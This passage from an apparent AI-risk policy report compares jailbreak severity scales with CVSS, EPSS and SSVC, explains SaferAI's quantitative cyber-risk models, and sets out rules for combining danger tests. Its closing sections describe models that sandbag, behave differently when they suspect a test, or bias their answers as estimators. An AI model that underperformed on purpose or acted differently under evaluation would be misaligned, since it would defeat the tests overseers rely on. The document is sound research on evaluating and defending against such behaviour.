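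With this baseline, assessors could also miss a risk that several companies' models create together. Suppose two companies' models can both break into hardened networks, and attackers have jailbroken both. If assessors count the other company's jailbroken model as an existing tool when rating each jailbreak, they will rate both CJS-0 because neither adds anything, even though together the jailbreaks gave attackers an ability that nobody had before. This is a version of the "risk creep" that worries the Forum. Assessors could avoid it by comparing each jailbreak only with what people can do without breaking any model's safeguards.

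### When adding scores suits an exponential scale

It may seem odd to add scores when the levels are supposed to grow exponentially, but addition can be the right method. Suppose the seriousness of a jailbreak comes from multiplying four things: how much it helps with each task, how many tasks it works on, what share of people can make it work and how many people know about it. If one more point on any axis always means twice as much, then:

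seriousness = 2^(capability gain) × 2^(breadth) × 2^(ease) × 2^(discoverability) = 2^(total score)

A jailbreak with a total of 12 would then be 16 times as serious as one with a total of 8. If each level covered an equal range of points, seriousness would increase by the same factor from one level to the next.

This also explains why only capability gain needs a gate. On a scale like this, a score of 0 multiplies the result by one. That is reasonable for breadth, because a technique that works on one vulnerability still works once, and for discoverability, because at least one person knows a confidential technique. But zero capability gain means that attackers get nothing, and adding a 0 to the sum doesn't reflect that.

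The assumption that every point multiplies seriousness by the same factor is much harder to defend. The axes rely on verbal descriptions, so the scores, like the numbered bands of a risk matrix, rank jailbreaks but don't measure how far apart they are. As an invented example, suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4 and each level above CJS-0 covers four points of the total, so that 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 8 is medium, 9 to 12 is high and 13 to 16 is critical. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, the assumption makes each point worth a factor of about 1.5.

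Publishing a secret technique could raise its discoverability from 0 to 4, which would make it five times as serious by this calculation. But the number of people who know about it might rise from one to 10,000, and the axis would need about 23 points instead of 4 to reflect that increase. Some of those people would never carry out an attack, so 23 is too many, but a factor of five still looks far too low.

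A sum can also give the same total to findings that have little in common. Suppose the company with the hacking model receives three reports:

| Report | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confidential technique that gives expert-level help with many kinds of attack, after many retries | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| A published prompt that gives slight help with one vulnerability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
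| A moderately useful technique that some hackers are sharing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

All three are medium with the invented cut-offs, but the company has good reason to fix the confidential technique first, because a leak would raise its total to 12 and its level to high. The published prompt is already as easy to find as it can be and is still of little use to an attacker. Developers could make such differences easier to see by publishing the four scores along with the level, as security teams do with the separate ratings behind a CVSS score.

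### What two decades of CVSS suggest

Anthropic cites CVSS as a model for its proposal. In the current version, assessors rate a software flaw on four groups of metrics and get a score from 0 to 10. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, the Base group covers qualities of the flaw that stay the same everywhere, the Threat group covers things that change over time, the Environmental group covers an organisation's own circumstances, and the Supplemental group covers extra information. If assessors leave the Threat and Environmental metrics blank, the calculation uses the worst case for both.

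NIST compares other organisations' CVSS ratings with its own, which gives some evidence of how often two assessors agree. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Apache Software Foundation* (2026) covers 40 flaws, each with eight ratings under the older version 3.1. Apache, which rates flaws in its own software, matched NIST on 251 of the 320 ratings, or 78.4 per cent. Two national response teams matched NIST more often, the Japanese team on 90.7 per cent of ratings (NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JPCERT/CC*, 2025) and the Taiwanese team on 93.8 per cent (NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for TWCERT/CC*, 2025).

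Even when people agree fairly often on single ratings, they can frequently disagree about the whole flaw. If each rating had an independent 78.4 per cent chance of matching, all eight CVSS ratings would match only 14 per cent of the time. At 93.8 per cent, all eight would match 60 per cent of the time. The true figures are probably higher, since disagreements are likely to cluster in a few difficult cases. But the CVSS questions are fairly narrow, such as whether an attacker needs to log in first. Whether a jailbreak "significantly accelerates" an expert is much more open to argument, and Anthropic's scale has only four axes, so a disagreement about one can easily change the level.

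CVSS version 3.1 uses a formula that turns verbal ratings such as "low" and "high" into numbers, so Krisper's objection to arithmetic on ranks applies to it. Version 4.0 partly avoids this problem by first sorting combinations of ratings into ordered levels. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* sets out the levels for harm that spreads to other systems. The level is high if the harm could threaten people's safety. If not, it is medium when the other systems suffer a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and low in all other cases. This step involves no addition, so several lesser effects cannot outrank a threat to safety. A jailbreak scale could use similar rules, for example that any public technique that gives expert-level help is rated at least CJS-3.

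A more practical complaint is that CVSS scores poorly predict which flaws attackers will use. A severe flaw that nobody exploits can outrank a moderate one that criminals use every day. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random.

EPSS is meant to fill this gap, using more than 1,400 features to estimate the probability that a flaw will be exploited. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work of a CVSS-based strategy. But EPSS doesn't account for how much harm a successful attack would do to a particular organisation. A flaw that attackers are almost certain to exploit may matter little on a computer that only displays the canteen menu.

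Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a score. Analysts answer a tree of questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, to decide how urgently their organisation should respond. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS with SSVC in its rules for how federal agencies prioritise repairs. SSVC still depends on data about each flaw, and those data are often incomplete.

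| System | What it rates | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe a software flaw is | A score from 0 to 10 | The Base metrics leave out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw |
| EPSS | How likely somebody is to exploit the flaw within 30 days | A probability | It leaves out how important the affected system is |
| SSVC | How urgently an organisation should respond | A decision | It needs data that may be missing |
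| Draft CJS scale | What a jailbreak gives attackers and how soon they could use it | A level from 0 to 4 | It has no axis for active use or deployment context |

An equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks probably won't exist for some time, because it would need a long record of which jailbreaks attackers had used and which they had ignored. Developers can see some misuse of their own services, but serious cases are still rare and nobody can monitor a downloaded model.

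A decision tree would be easier to build. The company with the hacking model could first ask whether anyone is using the jailbreak in a real attack, and block it immediately if so. If not, it could ask whether the technique is public and whether it helps experts, and set a deadline accordingly. Anthropic has already promised something like the first step. It will start deploying safeguards against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems. None of the four axes records active use, so assessors would have to consider it when deciding whether to raise the level.

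Deployment context is harder to add to a single public rating because it differs between customers. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems on its own than in a customer-service chatbot. Under CVSS, each organisation can adjust for such differences using the Environmental metrics, but the newsletter says most never do. For jailbreaks, a developer could at least publish separate levels for its chatbot and its agents.

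### Who decides the rating

A better scale would have settled the Fable 5 dispute only if both sides had trusted whoever applied it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Developers listen to its reports, but they dispute how severe the jailbreaks are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee to act.

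CNAS would give the job to two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it on four axes. Three of these roughly match Anthropic's axes for breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth is depth, or whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that stops working after one answer cannot get a model to carry out a whole intrusion. Testing other companies' models would have given officials independent evidence on whether Fable 5 had revealed anything new.

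Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. The Forum's backing matters because rival developers may at least come to describe jailbreaks in the same terms.

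The ratings are not independent, since the Forum's members build the models. Resilient Cyber had already warned that a scale run by the developers would face the same doubts as one run by software vendors. The newsletter favours an outside body such as OWASP, a security organisation working on a broader scoring system for AI flaws, though its author is a founding member of that project. NIST's checks on CVSS suggest a more modest arrangement, in which developers would rate jailbreaks of their own models and a public body would re-rate a sample and publish how often the ratings agreed.

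## Statistical models that turn test results into estimates of harm

A statistical risk model estimates how much harm a danger will do, usually as an amount per year with a range around it, whereas a rating such as "High" or CJS-3 only ranks the danger. If the model's estimate were reliable, a regulator could compare it directly with a risk threshold.

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation in Paris, published a method for building such models in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the risk of an attack into four factors and multiply them:

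expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that, without help from AI, 100 criminal groups each make two attempts a year to break into companies, 5 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. That comes to 200 attempts, 10 successes and $100 million of damage a year. The company with the hacking model needs to know how much more damage there would be if these groups could use its model.

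### How SaferAI builds a risk model

In the first of six steps, analysts choose which attacks to model, describing each by its attacker, target and method. SaferAI's lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so the analysts drop those that are unrealistic, historically rare or unlikely to benefit from AI. For example, they would drop an amateur's attack on a well-guarded defence site.

They then split each attack into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. An attacker might have to get into a network, reach the important machines and lock the files. Because every stage must succeed, the analysts take the probability of completing each stage, given that the attacker has completed the one before, and multiply these together. Some stages can be completed in more than one way. If an attacker can try two independent ways into the network, one with a 30 per cent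 chance of working and the other with a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.20, or 44 per cent.

The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk when attackers get little or no help from AI. The analysts use incident reports and industry data, and a specialist reviews the result. To test this review, Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario, along with the supporting reasons. They warned the reviewer that some values might be false, but didn't tell him which ones. His comments on all three favoured moving back towards the original figures. For example, they had changed one probability from 50 to 85 per cent, and he thought 85 was probably a little high and suggested 60. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test involved one forewarned reviewer and the researchers had marked the source material for all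 three estimates as weak.

Next, the analysts pick tests of the skills that each stage needs, and ask experts how each factor would change with the test results. They use Delphi elicitation, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them as a group and then revise them. SaferAI's version does not require the experts to agree. For each factor, an expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range.

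For the hacking model, the best guesses might look like this:

| Stage | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with the hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 40% | 50% |
| Reach the important machines | 50% | 60% |
| Lock the files before anyone reacts | 25% | 40% |
| Whole attack | 5% | 12% |

Gains of 10 to 15 percentage points at each stage more than double the chance that the whole attack succeeds, which raises expected damage from $100 million to $240 million a year. If the AI model also saves each group enough time to make three attempts a year instead of two, expected damage rises to $360 million.

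In the last step, SaferAI combines the estimates and their ranges in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event's probability depends on its direct causes. The AI model's test results are at the top, with arrows to the factors they affect, so entering a better result changes all of those factors at once.

A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Using one expert's ranges in each round avoids combining a pessimist's estimate of the number of attackers with an optimist's estimate of their chance of success.

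### How experts interpret a test score

The link between a test score and a real attack depends almost entirely on expert judgement. In a SaferAI pilot published in March 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts about one stage of an attack on a large American company, when criminals create and deploy malware (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*).

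The researchers used five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises that lists the fastest human team's time for each. For the chosen tasks, these times ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts imagined an AI model that could reliably solve it but nothing harder, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. The researchers told the experts that the chance without AI was 25 per cent.

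The experts' estimates suggested a chance of 30 to 35 per cent with the AI models of the time, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Seven experts finished the exercise, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

Much of the disagreement was between the two groups into which the researchers had divided the experts. These are the remaining five experts' estimates for the second-hardest task, before and after each group's discussion:

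| Expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, first expert | 55% | 60% |
| Group A, second expert | 40% | 55% |
| Group A, third expert | 60% | 60% |
| Group B, first expert | 35% | 33% |
| Group B, second expert | 32% | 33% |

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 percentage points to 25. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve such difficult problems would help them greatly. Group B argued that real malware development is messier than an isolated exercise, and that few criminals know how to use an AI model well.

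Both arguments are reasonable, and more exercises of the same kind would not settle which is right. With only one group, the researchers would have reported either about 58 per cent or 33 per cent, with little sign of disagreement. Five people are too few to show how often this happens, but agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between people who have not spoken.

Murray and colleagues conclude that the field needs tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift trials. They also found that the experts wanted more detail about the scenario, including how strong the defences were and how much time the criminals had.

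### Results of the cyber study

SaferAI applied the full method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated AI's effect on only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Even that required about 50 estimates from each person in each of two rounds.

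For the other eight scenarios, the researchers told an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. A human expert then looked for implausible values. The test results came from Cybench and from BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

The researchers compared expected damage in a baseline world without useful AI with expected damage at two levels of AI ability. The first was the best available in October 2025, when the leading results were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in both. Expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the first level, and it generally rose again at the second. None of the four factors explained the increase across all the scenarios, so AI seems to affect both the number of attacks and how well they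 work.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell at the October 2025 level. The AI estimators reasoned that unreliable tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from how they set their ranges. Some baseline ranges included a small chance of very high values, which raised the average. The AI estimators often replaced these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the calculated damage even if the risk has not fallen.

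Phishing showed the largest increase at that level, although neither test measures how well a model persuades people. The AI estimators relied partly on what they knew about AI-written emails. Their estimate may well be correct, but it depends little on the test results that are supposed to support it.

The ransomware scenario for small companies allowed a direct comparison, because both people and the AI model estimated it:

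| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, such as the chance of completing a stage | The AI estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average |
| Quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage | The AI estimates were often lower, by up to 70% |
| Total increase in damage | The human estimate was much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten |
| Effect of solving a harder task | Total risk always rose in the human estimates, but sometimes fell in the AI ones |

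The results for the other eight scenarios could therefore be too low. The human estimates are not a reliable benchmark either. Experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and more so on harder tasks. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third of its size, which would mean that AI makes attackers less effective.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as someone aware of being an outlier might. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts took the disagreement into account and others hardly did.

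Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI model, with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. The best available models have changed a great deal since October 2025 and can now take over a well-defended practice network without human help, so the results for a model that solves every task are probably the better guide to the present.

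### How errors multiply

The first estimate for the hacking model also multiplied four inputs that could each be wrong by a factor of three, but it gave the range only for cases where all four were too high or all four were too low. To see how much that matters, suppose the true value of each input to the $100 million baseline has a 90 per cent chance of lying between a third and three times its estimate, and follows a lognormal distribution, so that the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor.

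If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out. For *n* factors that are each uncertain by a factor of *k*, the uncertainty in the product is:

independent errors: k^√n = 3^√4 = 9

errors that all run the same way: kⁿ = 3⁴ = 81

With independent errors, the 90 per cent range for the damage is about $11 million to $900 million a year. If the errors all run together, it is about $1.2 million to $8.1 billion. The table adds an intermediate case, in which every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5:

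| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Errors all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty factor | 9 | 32 | 81 |
| 90% range | $11 million to $900 million | $3 million to $3.2 billion | $1.2 million to $8.1 billion |
| Average damage | $240 million | $930 million | $3.5 billion |
| Chance of more than $1 billion | 4% | 14% | 19% |

The middle estimate is $100 million in every column, but the average is higher because the true figure could be billions of dollars more and can't be below zero. A company that reported only the middle estimate would hide most of the expected harm, and one that assumed independent errors could still understate it many times over.

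### A threshold for cyber risk

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity propose using a Bayesian network to decide when the risk from AI-enabled cyber threats has become too high. They object that many existing thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow threat scenarios, with little evidence connecting them to real harm. They would also assess the attackers, the wider conditions and the likely impact.

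Two cases from 2025 suggest why a test score is not enough. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI for 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whom they target and how much they let the AI do, and a capability test measures none of these. Some company thresholds already refer to harm. Google's cyber threshold, for instance, requires enough uplift "for additional expected harm at severe scale". A developer cannot tell from a hacking score alone whether its model has reached that threshold.

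Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, so that people can see when a model is approaching one. SaferAI's method follows the stages of particular attacks, while the Berkeley network represents the wider conditions that determine the risk, including defences. The researchers illustrate the network with phishing, where AI can help attackers send more messages and make them more personal and convincing, but can also help to block them. They do not propose a single definitive threshold.

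A regulator could require that the chance of more than $1 billion of damage in a year stay below 5 per cent. In the worked example, that chance would be 4 per cent if the errors were independent, but 14 per cent if they had a correlation of 0.5. The regulator would need to specify how companies should treat shared errors, or a company could meet the limit by assuming that the errors were independent.

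Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Large networks also need many estimates. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of eight combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024 probabilities.

### What a risk model adds to a checklist

A checklist might ask whether an AI model can write malware and whether criminals are likely to want it. Two assessors could answer yes to both questions while imagining very different amounts of damage. With a risk model, they have to state their assumptions as numbers. An assessor who believes there are 50 criminal groups instead of 100 can change that figure and see the estimated damage fall by half.

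Analysts can also use sensitivity analysis to find out which assumptions matter most, changing one input at a time to see how far the result moves. Suppose they know the number of criminal groups only to within a factor of 10, but each of the other three factors to within a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 11. Knowing the other three factors exactly would reduce that only to 10, but narrowing the number of groups to within a factor of 3 would reduce it to about 3.7. The company should therefore spend its research budget on counting attackers rather than on another hacking test.

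The same approach can guide spending on defence. In SaferAI's step-by-step models, a stage that AI makes much easier is a natural place to add protection, and a stage where attackers still usually fail is a place to keep existing defences strong.

Finally, analysts can update a risk model with new data. Suppose the model predicted 10 successful attacks in a year, but security firms recorded 30. If the records are complete, the analysts no longer need to estimate the number of groups, their attempts and their success rate separately, because the count gives the product of all three. The new middle estimate is $300 million a year. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the damage per attack, so the range narrows from $11 million to $900 million to roughly $100 million to $900 million.

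Records of real attacks are incomplete, since many victims keep quiet and some never notice the attack. But a numerical prediction can still be checked against them and found wrong, unlike a prediction of "significant" uplift. For example, Murray and colleagues report that one of their ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, and they think the rise should be large enough for security firms to see.

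### False precision, missing scenarios and shared errors

A figure such as $240 million can look far more certain than the guesses behind it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that participants doubted whether the available data justified very detailed risk models. Splitting an attack into more stages can reveal useful detail, but it also adds guesses, and small changes to those guesses can greatly alter the result.

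The usual reply is that analysts should publish ranges and use the results mainly for comparisons. Two risk models might produce different estimates of annual damage but the same ranking of two defences, which may be all a security team needs to know. The participants also favoured building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the results are similar, people can have more confidence in them, and if they differ, analysts learn which assumptions matter. These are good reasons to use risk models to set priorities, but much weaker reasons to use one to approve a release, where the actual level of risk matters.

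Companies can combine the numerical estimate with fixed requirements instead of relying on it alone. Touzet and colleagues surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five use both. Fixed requirements are difficult to apply to AI because developers do not understand their models well enough to guarantee that a model will never do a particular thing.

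Missing scenarios are harder to deal with. Nine kinds of attack cannot cover everything criminals might do, so their combined damage may be well below the true total. The workshop participants suggested that many current methods in effect give a lower bound, which can show that a risk is too high but not that it is low enough. SaferAI's figures may not even be a lower bound, because ignoring safeguards and better defences pushes them upwards.

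SaferAI's selection also favours attacks that have happened before. Murray and colleagues recognised that AI might create new kinds of attacker, including AI agents, but judged that novel scenarios were probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents carried out break-ins within that time, and none of the nine scenarios had an AI agent as the attacker. The list was reasonable but soon became incomplete, though the incidents do not show that such attacks account for much of the total damage.

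Very large losses create a similar gap. SaferAI asks experts about the average damage per attack, and people struggle to account for a one-in-a-thousand disaster when estimating an average. The researchers recommend modelling such disasters separately.

Shared errors are probably the most serious objection, because they make the ranges meant to prevent false precision less reliable. According to the workshop paper, AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Most current risk models still treat their inputs as independent. Estimating every relationship would take a lot of work, since 5 inputs form 10 pairs and 10 inputs form 45.

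SaferAI deals with part of the problem by linking the stages through the test results and drawing all the factors in each round from the same expert, so that person's optimism or pessimism carries through all of them. But this cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share. For example, if an AI model were sandbagging, every estimate based on its test results would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of such an error to matter more than anything else in the risk model, but they have not yet included it.

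Experts' opinions can be related too, because they read the same reports and talk to one another. A standard formula shows how much information is lost when every pair of experts' errors has the same correlation:

equivalent number of independent experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Nine experts whose judgments have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.6 independent experts. Five AI "experts" that are all one model playing different parts might have a correlation of 0.8, which would make them equivalent to only 1.2 independent experts. In SaferAI's study, the AI estimators agreed with one another more than the human experts did, which could reflect a lack of variety.

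The workshop participants disagreed about using AI systems as estimators. AI systems are fast and cheap, and few people understand both AI and a field such as biology. But the AI systems would be estimating the danger from systems much like themselves, and a sufficiently capable one might recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. Professional forecasters are another option, although nobody has established how well they can judge highly technical questions, such as how much an AI model helps at one stage of an attack.

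### Checking risk models before anyone relies on them

Insurers can check a flood model against decades of floods, but nobody can check a model of catastrophic AI risk this way, because the catastrophes have not happened and the aim is to prevent them. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend checking the parts that researchers can observe. For instance, analysts could record their risk model's predictions before an uplift trial with novice hackers and then compare them with the results, as SaferAI hopes to do. Such a trial could show that an estimate for one stage is badly wrong, but it couldn't confirm the number of attackers or the damage they would do.

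The workshop paper also calls for tests designed around particular attack scenarios and a record of the assumption behind each number. Participants generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, as well as on fixed dates.

Some participants thought that developers should build at least the basic risk models, since they are responsible for the AI models, and that outside evaluators should use independent information to challenge the results. An organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit that developer's risk model. The public could see the main findings, while only trusted technical bodies would see more sensitive material, such as detailed scenarios, input values or parts of the risk model's structure. Developers would need some legal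 protection, or they might hide a danger they had found but not yet fixed.

For an overall assessment, the participants discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares many independent models. They also saw weaknesses in such a body, because governments have pressed the panel to present cautious conclusions, and AI companies would have strong reasons to press an AI equivalent to do the same.

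The paper concludes that the most important task for now is to set up arrangements for repeatedly developing, checking and reviewing risk models, without waiting to settle every technical question. Its lead authors helped create the SaferAI and Berkeley approaches, so they have an interest in the work continuing, but this also makes their long list of weaknesses more credible. However, if regulators rely on the estimates before trials have tested even a few of the stages, official review could make the numbers seem more reliable than the evidence supports.

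## How each combining rule behaves when its inputs are wrong

All the measures in the preceding schemes are sometimes wrong, and the combining rule helps determine whether those errors let dangerous models through or hold back safe ones. Doctors face the same problem when they combine several tests for one disease. They call an all-of rule "believe the negative", because one negative result clears the patient, and an any-of rule "believe the positive". *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives formulas for any number of tests, which also work for AI models.

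### Four measures under different rules

Suppose a company has four measures of whether a model is dangerous. Each flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. Their errors are independent, so when one measure misses a dangerous model, the others are no more likely than usual to miss it.

Under an all-of rule, the company treats a model as dangerous only if all four measures flag it:

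dangerous models caught: 0.8⁴ = 41%

safe models flagged: 0.1⁴ = 0.01%

Under an any-of rule, a model escapes only if all four measures clear it:

dangerous models caught: 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%

safe models flagged: 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

A two-of-four rule clears a model if no measure flags it or only one does. Any of the four could be that one, which is why the formula contains a 4:

dangerous models caught: 1 − 0.2⁴ − 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³ = 97.3%

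safe models flagged: 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 5.2%

Compared with any-of, two-of-four catches 2.6 percentage points fewer dangerous models but removes about 85 per cent of the false alarms.

Several other rules are the same as these when every result is a yes or a no. An equally weighted average with a pass mark of one-half is the same as two-of-four, and a product is the same as all-of. A gate is different because one measure limits the share of dangerous models the company can catch. If a model is flagged only when it fails one particular measure and at least one of the other three, the company catches 0.8 × (1 − 0.2³), or 79.4 per cent, of dangerous models. Improving the other three cannot raise that above 80 per cent.

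Böttcher and colleagues show that filters in sequence make the same errors as an all-of rule. The sequence needs fewer tests because the second filter runs only on models the first one flagged. If 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and the first filter flags 16 of them and 8 safe ones, the company runs 124 tests instead of 200. But two such filters catch only 64 per cent of dangerous models. The first filter should therefore flag nearly every dangerous model, even if it also flags many safe ones.

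Rules can also contain other rules. In Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, analysts list several sets of abilities, each sufficient for a particular attack. A model poses the risk if it has every ability in at least one set. This is an any-of rule made up of all-of rules. If the company grouped the four measures into two such sets of two, it would catch 87 per cent of dangerous models and flag 2 per cent of safe ones.

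### What a shared error changes

Now suppose that one dangerous model in ten escapes every measure, perhaps because it deliberately underperforms. Each measure still catches 80 per cent of dangerous models overall, so someone who checked the measures one at a time would notice nothing. To reach 80 per cent, each must catch 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 88.9 per cent, of the dangerous models that are not hidden. The results become:

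any-of: 0.9 × (1 − 0.111⁴) = 90.0%

two-of-four: 0.9 × (1 − 0.111⁴ − 4 × 0.889 × 0.111³) = 89.5%

all-of: 0.9 × 0.889⁴ = 56%

| Rule | Dangerous models caught, independent errors | Dangerous models caught, shared error | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 41.0% | 56.2% | 0.01% |
| One as a gate, then any of the other three | 79.4% | 79.9% | 2.7% |
| Three of four | 81.9% | 84.3% | 0.4% |
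| Either of two pairs | 87.0% | 86.0% | 2.0% |
| Two of four | 97.3% | 89.5% | 5.2% |
| Any | 99.8% | 90.0% | 34.4% |

The all-of rule improves because the measures now agree more often, which the rule requires. An any-of rule works better when the measures disagree, because one can then catch a dangerous model that another misses. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same opposite effects in medicine. Even with this improvement, a company using an all-of rule misses more than four in ten dangerous models.

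Adding more measures of the same kind cannot raise the company's detection rate above 90 per cent. With ten measures instead of four, an any-of rule would still catch 90.0 per cent of dangerous models, but the share of safe models it flagged would rise from 34 to 65 per cent. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less likely to detect the cases the first missed. In the example, the second measure catches 44 per cent of the dangerous models the first missed, the third catches 9 per cent of those the first two missed, and the fourth catches 1 per cent of those the first three missed. By then, almost all the remaining dangerous models are hidden ones.

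Fanshawe and colleagues describe a repeated test for bowel cancer in which the first round detected 9 of 10 cancers. If the errors had been independent, a second round under an any-of rule should have raised the detection rate to 99 per cent. Instead, the second round missed the same cancer, so the rate stayed at 90 per cent, while false alarms rose from 129 to 177 among 1,299 people without cancer. Ten cancers are too few to give a reliable rate, but the results are in the direction the theory predicts.

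A shared error also makes clean results less reassuring. If one model in five is dangerous and all four measures clear a model, the chance that it is dangerous is about 1 in 1,600 with independent errors, but 1 in 27 with the shared error. A company that wrongly assumed independence would underestimate that chance by a factor of about 60.

Companies rarely know how closely their measures' errors are related, so Böttcher and colleagues use the Boole–Fréchet inequalities to calculate the best and worst cases. For these four measures, an any-of rule catches between 80 and 100 per cent of dangerous models, which is at least as many as a single measure catches. An all-of rule catches between 20 and 80 per cent, so at best it matches a single measure.

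Using measures that fail for different reasons reduces shared error. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) explains that medical tests tend to share errors when they have a similar biological basis, or when they all detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Tests that detect different groups of patients may instead detect cases the others miss. Four sets of exam questions for an AI model have a similar basis, because they all depend on the model answering as well as it can.

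### Evidence that AI tests share errors

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an experiment in which a red team trained some models to hide their abilities on certain tests, and a blue team had to distinguish these from ordinary models. In the first phase, the blue team read transcripts, tried prompts that might draw out hidden abilities, and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It misclassified all but one of the models. The three methods failed together even though they seem different enough to avoid shared errors. However, the red team had designed its models to defeat these methods, so the result shows only that such a failure is possible.

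Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026) examined the written reasoning of AI models as they controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test, compared with 39 per cent of the others. The suspicion didn't always make models more careful, though. One model reasoned that it was probably expected to go ahead with a risky pour as part of the test, and it did.

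*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should restrict their safety claims once they have evidence that a model behaves differently in tests. In roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test. In research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore have come from the models recognising tests better, and every test they recognised would have overstated the improvement.

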